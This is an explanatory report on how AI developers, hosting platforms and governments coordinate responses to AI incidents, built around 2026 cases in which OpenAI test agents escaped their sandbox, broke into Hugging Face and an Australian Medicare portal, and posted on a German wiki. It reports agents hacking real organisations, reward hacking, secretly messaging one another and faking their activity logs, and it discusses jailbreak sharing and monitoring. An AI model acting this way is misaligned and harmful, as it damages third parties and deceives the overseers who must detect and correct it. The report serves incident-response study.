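# How companies coordinate the response to AI incidents across the supply chain

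## What is an AI incident, and who in the supply chain can see it or stop it?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system causes harm. Examples include a chatbot encouraging a distressed user to hurt himself, or an AI program breaking into a company's servers without being told to. Some definitions also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

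The system involved in an incident usually depends on several companies, which together make up the AI supply chain. A developer trains the model. A cloud provider rents out the computing power on which the model runs, and often resells access to the model. Hosting platforms store and distribute models and datasets, tool suppliers make the software that connects a model to the web or to a database, and testing contractors probe models for dangerous abilities. Deployers build the finished model into their own products. When something goes wrong, the evidence and the means of stopping it are spread across these companies, which is why companies have begun to build joint arrangements for warning each other and acting together, alongside the channels that governments run.

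An event in July 2026 shows the difficulty. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, choosing and carrying out their own steps towards a goal. They were kept in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, the best-known hosting platform, to get the answers to the test.

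### Four definitions and one break-in

Whether that break-in counts as an incident depends on the definition. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, uses the broadest of the main definitions. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), it covers any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The database's editors filed the break-in as Incident 1604 and dated it 11 July, a date they inferred from Hugging Face's statement.

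The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, draws a line between harm that happened and harm that might. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event, or series of events, where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms:

- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
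- violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could cause such harm but has not is a "hazard". The break-in fits the definition of an incident fairly well. The OECD runs a monitor that collects cases from public sources. Its entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), attributes the hacking directly to the system's malfunction and unauthorised use.

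California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since 2026, is far narrower. It requires developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to notify the state of a "critical safety incident". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds. The first is theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is loss of control of a model with the same result. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes true, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's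 controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) checks the break-in against this list. Nobody was physically injured and the monetary damage was limited, so only the deception clause could apply. The paper finds deception arguable. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but public accounts in July did not reveal whether the agents had hidden their efforts. The exception for evaluations probably did not help OpenAI, because the test was designed to elicit hacking skill on set tasks, not to produce an attack on a real company. The last element, increased catastrophic risk, looked hardest to satisfy.

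State officials reached the same conclusion. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The site's own summary, that SB 53 covers events outside an evaluation, is too broad, because the exception for evaluations appears only in the deception clause. Later that month METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, but it adds less to the case for catastrophic risk. A lawyer could point out that the hack was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the statute lists among the routes to catastrophe. However, the scale of harm must also be foreseeable, and it would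 be hard to argue that hacking an answer key could foreseeably lead to 50 casualties.

New York and Illinois have adopted the identical definition, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the same gap exists in three states.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). Near misses fall outside this definition. DLA Piper, a law firm, says the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague.

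The Act also uses the term in two separate duties. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems (a legal category for the uses that the Act regulates most closely) on the EU market must report an incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the harm, or the reasonable likelihood of one. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk", report under Article 55 instead, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on the high-risk duty expressly excludes these providers. In a case like the break-in, the main dispute would probably be whether an intrusion and some stolen test answers amount to "serious harm to property".

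Some of this variety is harmless. An archive meant to reveal patterns can define incidents broadly with little harm, but a legal definition determines who must report and who is in breach. The dispute is over how low the legal threshold for reporting should be. Arnold and Llerena object that California's deception clause requires a company to settle contested questions, such as whether an agent deceived anyone, before it has to report, even though reports are meant to provide the information needed to settle them. Mission Local quotes the emergency office's answer that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI has since moved some way towards the critics. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as wanting SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct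 that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That requirement would not by itself oblige companies to report such conduct.

### Attacks, misuse, malfunction and agents that exceed their instructions

Incidents also differ in what went wrong, which affects who has to act. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a workshop of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Raunak and Cihon (2026) propose two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. Their examples include model theft, poisoned training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker's input makes a model act against its user. In an AI-induced incident, harm results from the system's use or failure.

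The latter category includes both misuse and malfunction, which need different responses. When people misuse a model, as when a state-backed group spreads a hacking campaign over several accounts with one provider, the response begins with finding and closing the accounts. A malfunction has no human culprit. The model invents facts, flatters a user's delusions, or fails while running something important, and someone has to repair it or take it out of the product.

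In NIST's scheme, an agent exceeding its instructions is a form of malfunction. The slides list "reward hacking", where a system finds a way to score well that its makers did not intend. Such cases deserve separate treatment because they look exactly like an attack to the victim. The July break-in arguably belongs in both of NIST's categories, as a compromise of infrastructure that hosts models and datasets for Hugging Face and as an AI-induced incident for OpenAI. NIST plans separate workstreams for the two categories, so whoever writes the guidance will have to decide where such a case goes.

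Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports an objection to the terms "rogue" models and "loss of human control" from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. She argued that they confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, in a system that people had directed to hack and given the tools to do it. She has a point about causes, since on her account the fault lies with the people who set the task and built the sandbox. The distinction matters less to the company under attack, which has to remove an intruder either way.

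### Who sees what, and who can do what

Each company in the chain sees the part of an event that passes through its own systems and can switch off only what it runs.

| Role | What it can observe | What it alone can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts, outputs and safety-filter alerts on its own service; logs of training runs and internal tests | Change the model or withdraw it from its service; suspend an account there; halt an internal run |
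| Cloud provider | Which customer rents which machines, how heavily, and with what network traffic | Cut off the computing power |
| Hosting platform | Uploads, downloads, log-ins and its own security alerts | Remove a model or dataset from the platform; revoke the credentials it issued |
| Tool supplier | Calls that reach its software; flaws in its own code | Disable the integration for all its customers; issue the official fix |
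| Testing contractor | The design of the test, its intended targets and its network set-up | Correct or shut down the test environment it runs |
| Deployer | Effects on its users and staff; complaints; the permissions it gave the system | Switch the feature off in its product; withdraw those permissions |

These powers depend on who operates which system, so contracts and company structure can change who holds them. A cloud provider that resells a model may hold the customer's account, and then the developer cannot close that account itself. Some companies fill several of the roles. Once a developer has published a model's weights for download, no one can recall the copies.

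Developers have the fullest view of what a model does. Sidhu and colleagues describe layers of automated checks: filters that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. But developers see only text and actions, and the harm often happens elsewhere. They can't see someone act on bad advice, and harm spread thinly over many people may not trigger any alert. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents they analyzed in generative AI cloud services. Those incidents were faults in running services, which engineers know how to monitor, so people may well report a larger share of subtler harms. More logging would help, but it would reduce users' privacy.

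In the July break-in, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion but could not identify its source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's anomaly detection, which uses a language model to sort security signals, flagged the compromise, and that the company then reconstructed events from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. When Hugging Face went public on 16 July, it still did not know which model was driving the agent or who was operating it, according to the security firm Elcomsoft. OpenAI had the missing information, since the agents were running in its own test, but according to KQED it did not connect the attack to that test until days after Hugging Face had shut the intrusion down.

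Modal, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes for running code, also held some of the evidence. Its technology chief told Reuters, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, that a Modal customer had left an endpoint open to anyone on the internet and the agent had used it, but that Modal's own platform had not been compromised. Counting Modal's customer, at least four parties held evidence. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers but could not stop them running, while OpenAI could stop them but had not yet linked them to the break-in.

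When a contracted test goes wrong, the affected company may also be unable to tell that AI was involved. The AI Incident Database describes an Anthropic evaluation with the testing firm Irregular in which a research model failed to reach its fictional target, then reportedly scanned about 9,000 real ones and compromised a company's application before recognising that the host was real. Only the people behind the test knew that the target was supposed to be fictional, and the application's owner would have had no way to distinguish the episode from an ordinary hack.

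### Sharing, reporting and response

Companies can close these gaps by sharing information with each other, reporting to the authorities, or acting together, but discussions of AI incidents often conflate the three. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, explained the differences in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026).

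Information sharing is continuous. Developers, researchers and governments exchange findings and warnings before any particular incident, so that they can all learn and prevent harm. It is usually voluntary and depends on trust; FMF members do it under an agreement signed in 2025. Incident reporting starts only when an event meets a set definition. Information then flows one way, typically from a company to a regulator within a legal deadline, for the purpose of oversight. Incident response happens in real time, once somebody has identified an incident, to contain and repair the damage. The affected company's own teams usually lead it, and information goes wherever it is needed. For example, Hugging Face was responding to an incident when it advised its users in July to replace their access tokens. Giving other platforms a list of the techniques the agents used, so that they could check their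 own logs, would be information sharing.

The FMF describes several harms from confusing these. If a remark in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, companies have good reason to say less there. If lawmakers write a reporting duty broadly enough to cover every anomaly, important reports get lost among unimportant ones. Companies also interpret vague terms differently, which makes the data hard to compare. Deadlines that require findings before an investigation is finished produce unreliable reports. Governments may assume that mandatory reporting provides for a response, when it only informs them of the event.

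The FMF concludes that near misses should mostly be reported through voluntary channels. This conclusion suits its members, since they are the companies that a wider reporting duty would cover. Dixon and Frase (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, instead favour mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses. The concern that wider reporting would create noise is still valid. Arnold and Llerena offer what seems the better compromise, a wide duty where the report is short and a narrow one where it is onerous. SB 53 already has a short form, which requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

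Even a perfect reporting form would not have ended the July break-in, because the office that receives it cannot revoke a token on Hugging Face or halt a test run inside OpenAI. The companies that can do those things first have to identify and contact each other.

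## How were the cross-company incidents of 2026 handled?

Hugging Face cut off its intruders on 13 July but did not know who was behind the attack. It and OpenAI took seven more days to discover that they were investigating the same event, even though they were in touch during that time. In a second case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal. The agency responsible did not know about the intrusion until OpenAI told it 83 days later.

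### Missed warnings inside OpenAI

People at OpenAI were the first in a position to warn Hugging Face, and they saw signs of trouble weeks before the July attack. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages on an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. On 26 May, agents also used login tokens they had found exposed online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July attack, and it isn't clear that anyone there knew about the repository at the time. If someone did, they could have warned Hugging Face more than six weeks before the attack that OpenAI's agents were using its customers' accounts.

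On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and advised that it did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity crashed OpenAI's copy of Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores and distributes software packages. On 5 July responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

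OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. At least two groups of staff had already seen it, the team in May and the responders in June, so the first failure to pass on a warning happened within a single company. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

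California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gives a harsher account in a lawsuit filed on 16 November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI had detected at least one escape before the attacks and continued testing. The two sides largely agree on the basic facts but disagree about whether the staff should have understood what they were seeing.

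OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may be true, but it is weaker evidence than a live success would be, because during its investigation OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to catch this kind of behaviour.

OpenAI did promptly warn one outside company, JFrog. On 6 July, the day after responders found the damage, it told JFrog about the flaw that the agents had exploited. OpenAI later reported further flaws and worked with JFrog to reproduce them and check the fixes. Willison points out that JFrog credited OpenAI with reporting eight flaws in the release notes for one version of Artifactory. This went quickly because software companies already follow coordinated disclosure, a custom in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix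 it before telling the public. The custom is little help to a company that discovers its own agents have been breaking out, because fixing Artifactory did not warn the companies that the agents might reach next.

### From the attack to the culprit

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, who takes the dates from Hugging Face's technical timeline. In a public statement on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, was working with outside forensic specialists, and would contact any affected customers or partners directly.

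Going public early helped because Hugging Face did not know whom to warn privately. Its public statement reached everybody, including OpenAI, whose agents had caused the incident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

Just after noon UTC on 19 July, an alarm flagged odd behaviour in OpenAI's research systems, and responders began shutting down the test about five and a half hours later. They found the first link to Hugging Face on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in someone else's account on a service run by another company, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". OpenAI got in touch so that Hugging Face could replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in, and that its investigation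 had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at Organization 1. Once the two security teams compared evidence, they matched the two incidents within a day.

OpenAI and Hugging Face might have made the connection sooner. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first came across the server's name. If it was before 17 July, Hugging Face held a clue that pointed to OpenAI while the two companies were already talking. Hugging Face's statement of 16 July also gave no server or account names that other companies could search for in their logs. There are good reasons to leave out such details, since they can tip off an attacker or cast suspicion on an innocent account holder. But a closed group of security teams could have circulated them, and OpenAI's staff might then have found the agents' traces on 16 July. That is a guess, because OpenAI's staff had evidence in June and early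 July and did not draw the right conclusion from it.

OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. A week later, it updated its statement to disclose that the agents had used four accounts on four services during the attack, and a few more in other tests, and promised to keep notifying the owners directly (OpenAI, 2026). By 23 July, staff believed they had shut down every job running the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version.

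To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's staff first sent the logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access to its models, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by then. If providers vetted likely victims in advance, those companies could avoid having their requests blocked during an incident.

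### The independent investigation and its limits

OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security firm, to check its findings, and asked two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored than in stealing the answers, which differs from OpenAI's explanation in July.

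The investigators took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI agreed to let them describe the general scope and terms of their work, but could remove any other non-public information from their text. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The scope of the review by Wijk and colleagues is a bigger worry. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), in a letter to OpenAI dated 9 September, cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their report covers some events from 26 June, but they focused mainly on that week. They did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or planned to prevent another,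 and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

The independent evidence stops on 13 July, the day Hugging Face expelled the agents and a week before OpenAI made the connection, so it covers little of how the companies coordinated. OpenAI is the only source for what its staff knew during that week and why the warnings in May and June led to no action. Some of its account is believable because it is unflattering, such as the missed alerts, which the company volunteered. Hugging Face's post-mortem helps with its own side of events, but OpenAI contributed to that document too.

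The Decoder reported in July that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to independent researchers, or at least let them review the findings. OpenAI took a step in that direction in November. According to Inc. Russia, it announced a pilot programme that will give Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. As in August, however, the access has limits, and they are much the same: Apollo Research may study only the models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

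### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics on medical spending on one of its websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened there from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

An internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the site between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June UTC). It retrieved both public and unpublished data, though the government has found no evidence that it reached anyone's personal records. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, apparently in error. The released documents and the prime minister's account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare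 Portal, Says Report* both put it in June.

Nobody in Australia noticed. OpenAI's security team found the intrusion during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and had documented it internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. Another 29 days went by before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, at 2.42 am on 10 September. That makes 83 days. (Counting from 18 June gives 84, but that uses UTC at one end and Canberra time at the other.)

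The first delay is understandable, since searching billions of runs takes time. The second is harder to defend, because OpenAI had a written record of an intrusion into a government server. During those 29 days, on 26 August, it also published its long report on the Hugging Face attack. It may have needed some of the time to establish what the agent had done, but it could have sent a short first notice and added the details later.

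OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security problems. The email described a "security vulnerability", explained that one of OpenAI's models had been able to read internal files and create a small test file on the server, and offered a briefing. Staff found the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After the weekend they began checking whether the flaw was real, and on 15 September Services Australia reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency that houses the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email.

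According to KBIA, ministers were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Canberra time, after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was unacceptable.

He was also right about how OpenAI reported the intrusion. A tip about a software flaw belongs in a public inbox, where staff sort it with everything else, and the portal did have a flaw to fix. But this time the sender's own agent was the intruder, and an agency needs to hear that directly from a person. OpenAI's chief executive could speak to the prime minister, so the company could surely have reached the agency's head of security. Services Australia was slow too, though OpenAI had made the email look like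 a routine report and staff handled it as one.

The emails also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready, which suggests the two sides had not firmly agreed on who would go public and when. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and agreed to send its chief strategy officer before a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). The affair has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

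### Notices to more than 100 organisations

Medicare was one of many cases. By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that the notices came out of a broad review OpenAI had been carrying out since the Hugging Face attack. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) puts the material under review at roughly 50 petabytes. Four of the recipients were Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*.

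Two months earlier, OpenAI had mentioned four services and a few other accounts. The larger figure is not directly comparable because it covers all kinds of conduct on other organisations' sites during training and testing. Still, anyone relying on the July statement would have badly underestimated how many organisations had reason to check their systems.

California's complaint alleges that most of the intrusions behind these notices had not become public and that some of them involved employees' personal data. Infobae reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had made only 27 of those cases public. Infobae's headline presents this as an admission by OpenAI, but the article attributes it to the attorney general. He had ordered OpenAI on 30 September to provide information. According to the complaint, the company replied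 with a 14-page letter that covered facts already public and did not include the documents he had requested. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and argues that the suit singles out one company for a risk that all the large developers face.

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported, without any help from OpenAI, that they had found roughly 17,000 posts by the company's agents on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that the company had stayed quiet about it for weeks. The researchers could rebuild the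 deleted pages because a wiki keeps a public history of its edits. Outsiders have no such record for private servers, so they are unlikely to catch many cases this way.

OpenAI may have become quicker since then. It announced its disclosure framework in mid-September. Another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, and five days later the company announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models, although California alleges that the pause lasted only five days.

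OpenAI has a point that other developers face the same risk. The Decoder cites METR as saying that Anthropic has reported similar incidents, and METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Outside contractors further complicate the response. When Anthropic ran a test with the contractor Irregular, either could have called the company the model broke into, and each could easily have assumed the other would.

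### How long each step took

The table counts from the day the agents first entered the victim's systems. A dash marks a step that none of these accounts dates.

| Incident | Detection | Attribution to OpenAI's agents | Notice to the victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Within 2 days by Hugging Face; 8 days by OpenAI | 9 days (20 July) | 9 days (20 July) | 5 days by Hugging Face; 10 days by OpenAI |
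| Medicare portal, from 19 June, Canberra time | No more than 54 days by OpenAI; never by the victim | No more than 54 days (by 12 August) | 83 days (10 September) | 97 days (24 September) |
| DSEwiki | — | — | — | 4 September by outside researchers; 5 September by OpenAI |
| More than 100 organisations | — | — | By 26 September | By 2 October |

Counting from 11 July makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was. It took 23 days from the alarm on 27 June to connect the test to an attack on another company.

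The big difference between the first two rows is that Hugging Face found the intruder itself. It then investigated and made a public statement, so OpenAI could compare findings with it as soon as OpenAI found the credentials. Services Australia had not found the intruder, so the timetable depended entirely on how fast OpenAI searched its old logs and how soon it chose to write. Many of the organisations on OpenAI's list were probably in the same position, since few are likely to have security staff like Hugging Face's.

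### What industry bodies did

In their own accounts, the companies do not mention any industry body relaying these warnings. OpenAI mentions Hugging Face, JFrog, CrowdStrike, its lawyers, METR and Redwood Research in describing its initial response. Hugging Face mentions forensic specialists and law enforcement. Companies sent the notices directly to each other or to a public inbox, or published them on a company blog.

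The clearest contribution by an industry body was *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), an analysis for companies that run AI agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes secure computing, published it on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's admission. Hundreds of chief information security officers reviewed the analysis, which took two weeks to produce. It was a way to share information, but it came too late to help Hugging Face respond.

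A month later OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology and financial companies signed an open letter on AI-enabled hacking, which was an appeal rather than a joint response. The signatories urged companies to make defence "an immediate leadership priority" and to fix existing weaknesses, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026).

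These accounts don't mention the Frontier Model Forum, but that is weak evidence that it played no part. Its members, including OpenAI, share information in confidence, so OpenAI could have warned its rivals in July without leaving a public trace. Hugging Face is not a member, though, so someone in the Forum would still have had to contact it directly.

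## How do rival developers share threat information through an industry association?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the forum's *Publications* list. Its job is to identify good safety practices and support standards, advance safety research, and help industry, governments, academics and civil society share information. It focuses on the most serious risks, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

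US tax law classes the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) as a business association under section 501(c)(6), although the FMF has a policy against lobbying. Its members fund it through fees that are small for companies of their size. The FMF's *Annual Report* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. Each company has one seat on the board, and four of the six board members hold policy or public-affairs posts. At its launch, the FMF also promised an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds, but its current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the board of company representatives.

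According to a 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a candidate must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for managing them, have a safety review that can delay or stop a release, and commit to supporting the Forum financially for at least three years. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A candidate therefore doesn't need the best model in the world, but a small laboratory or a bank that runs a chatbot would still have little chance of getting in.

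### The agreement of March 2025

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry association, spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to decide what rival companies could tell each other. It first tested information sharing on material that members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting around a model's safeguards, the FMF helped notify researchers at the other firms. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on people misusing OpenAI's models. All the members then signed a voluntary agreement, which the FMF made public on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

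The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data. A member might share a set of prompts that gets a model to write malware it ought to refuse.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might share the network addresses of a group that has been trying to steal a model's weights.
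- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale. A member might tell the others that its newest model, in testing, carried out a whole cyberattack without human help.

OpenAI could have shared news of the July break-in as a capability of concern, since the FMF's examples of such capabilities include offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy. The break-in doesn't fit the threats category well, because that category covers attacks on models and the agents attacked a hosting platform.

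The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information, and the Frontier Model Forum published the nine permitted uses in May 2026. Recipients may use it to improve their threat detection, monitoring, safeguards and safety evaluations. They may also use it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, train models to close known safety gaps, do safety research, write internal safety policies and plan their response to incidents. No other use is allowed, so a company can't use a rival's collection of difficult prompts to build a better product.

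That limit is hard to enforce. A company that learns that a competitor's unreleased model is very good at hacking also learns how far ahead the competitor is, and it can't forget this when planning its own releases. Capabilities of concern are therefore probably the hardest of the three categories to share candidly, while a jailbreak reveals much less about the business.

The FMF says it has legal and technical arrangements to keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not publicly explained how they work, including who inside each company may read a shared item, whether the item names its sender, and what happens to a member that misuses it. A company would want to know these things before reporting an embarrassing weakness.

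### From one firm's jailbreak to another firm's safeguard

If testers at one member company find a new jailbreak, the other members have reason to learn about it, because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models. The table shows how this information would move through the FMF's channel.

| Step | What the FMF has made public | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| A company finds the jailbreak | The agreement covers jailbreaks | How serious a jailbreak must be before the company thinks it worth sharing |
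| The company decides to share it | Sharing is voluntary | Who decides, and how long they take |
| The other members receive it | A private channel exists, and members have shared collections of jailbreaks | Whether all of them receive it, and whether they learn who found it |
| A recipient tries it on its own models | The agreement permits this | That recipients do it, and how soon |
| The recipient changes a safeguard | Sharing has led to improvements at member firms | Which safeguards changed, and at which firms |
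| The finder learns whether it helped | Nothing | Whether anyone reports back |

The change would probably be routine engineering. The recipient could add examples of the technique to the training data of the filters that screen prompts and answers, retrain them, and check that they don't block too many harmless requests. It could also train the model to refuse. The permitted uses include generating artificial training data to close a known gap.

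In the summer of 2026, a discovery at one member of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) led another to change a safeguard, though there is no public sign that the information went through the FMF. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), a summary of press coverage. The US Commerce Department then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model. Anthropic added a filter that reportedly blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique, and *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the model was back in service worldwide by 3 July. But Amazon and Anthropic had ways to talk outside the FMF, because Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, and the government's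 intervention gave Anthropic a much stronger reason to act quickly than a voluntary channel could.

Companies also disagree about how serious a given jailbreak is. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Adam Gleave and co-authors, says that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for fixing them, and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the developers, so he has better access than most. He and his co-authors also say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with concrete routes for reporting a jailbreak. An outsider's discovery may never reach a member company in a form that it could pass on.

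The FMF has started work on the severity problem. In November 2026 it released a first version of a rating scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. The scale combines scores for four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do
- how wide a range of abilities it unlocks
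- how easily someone can use it
- how easily someone else could discover it

A trick that anyone can paste into a chat window to get working attack code should rank far above one that takes an expert days and yields textbook material. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Anthropic had published its own draft scale in July, which it says it worked on with its partners in Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models.

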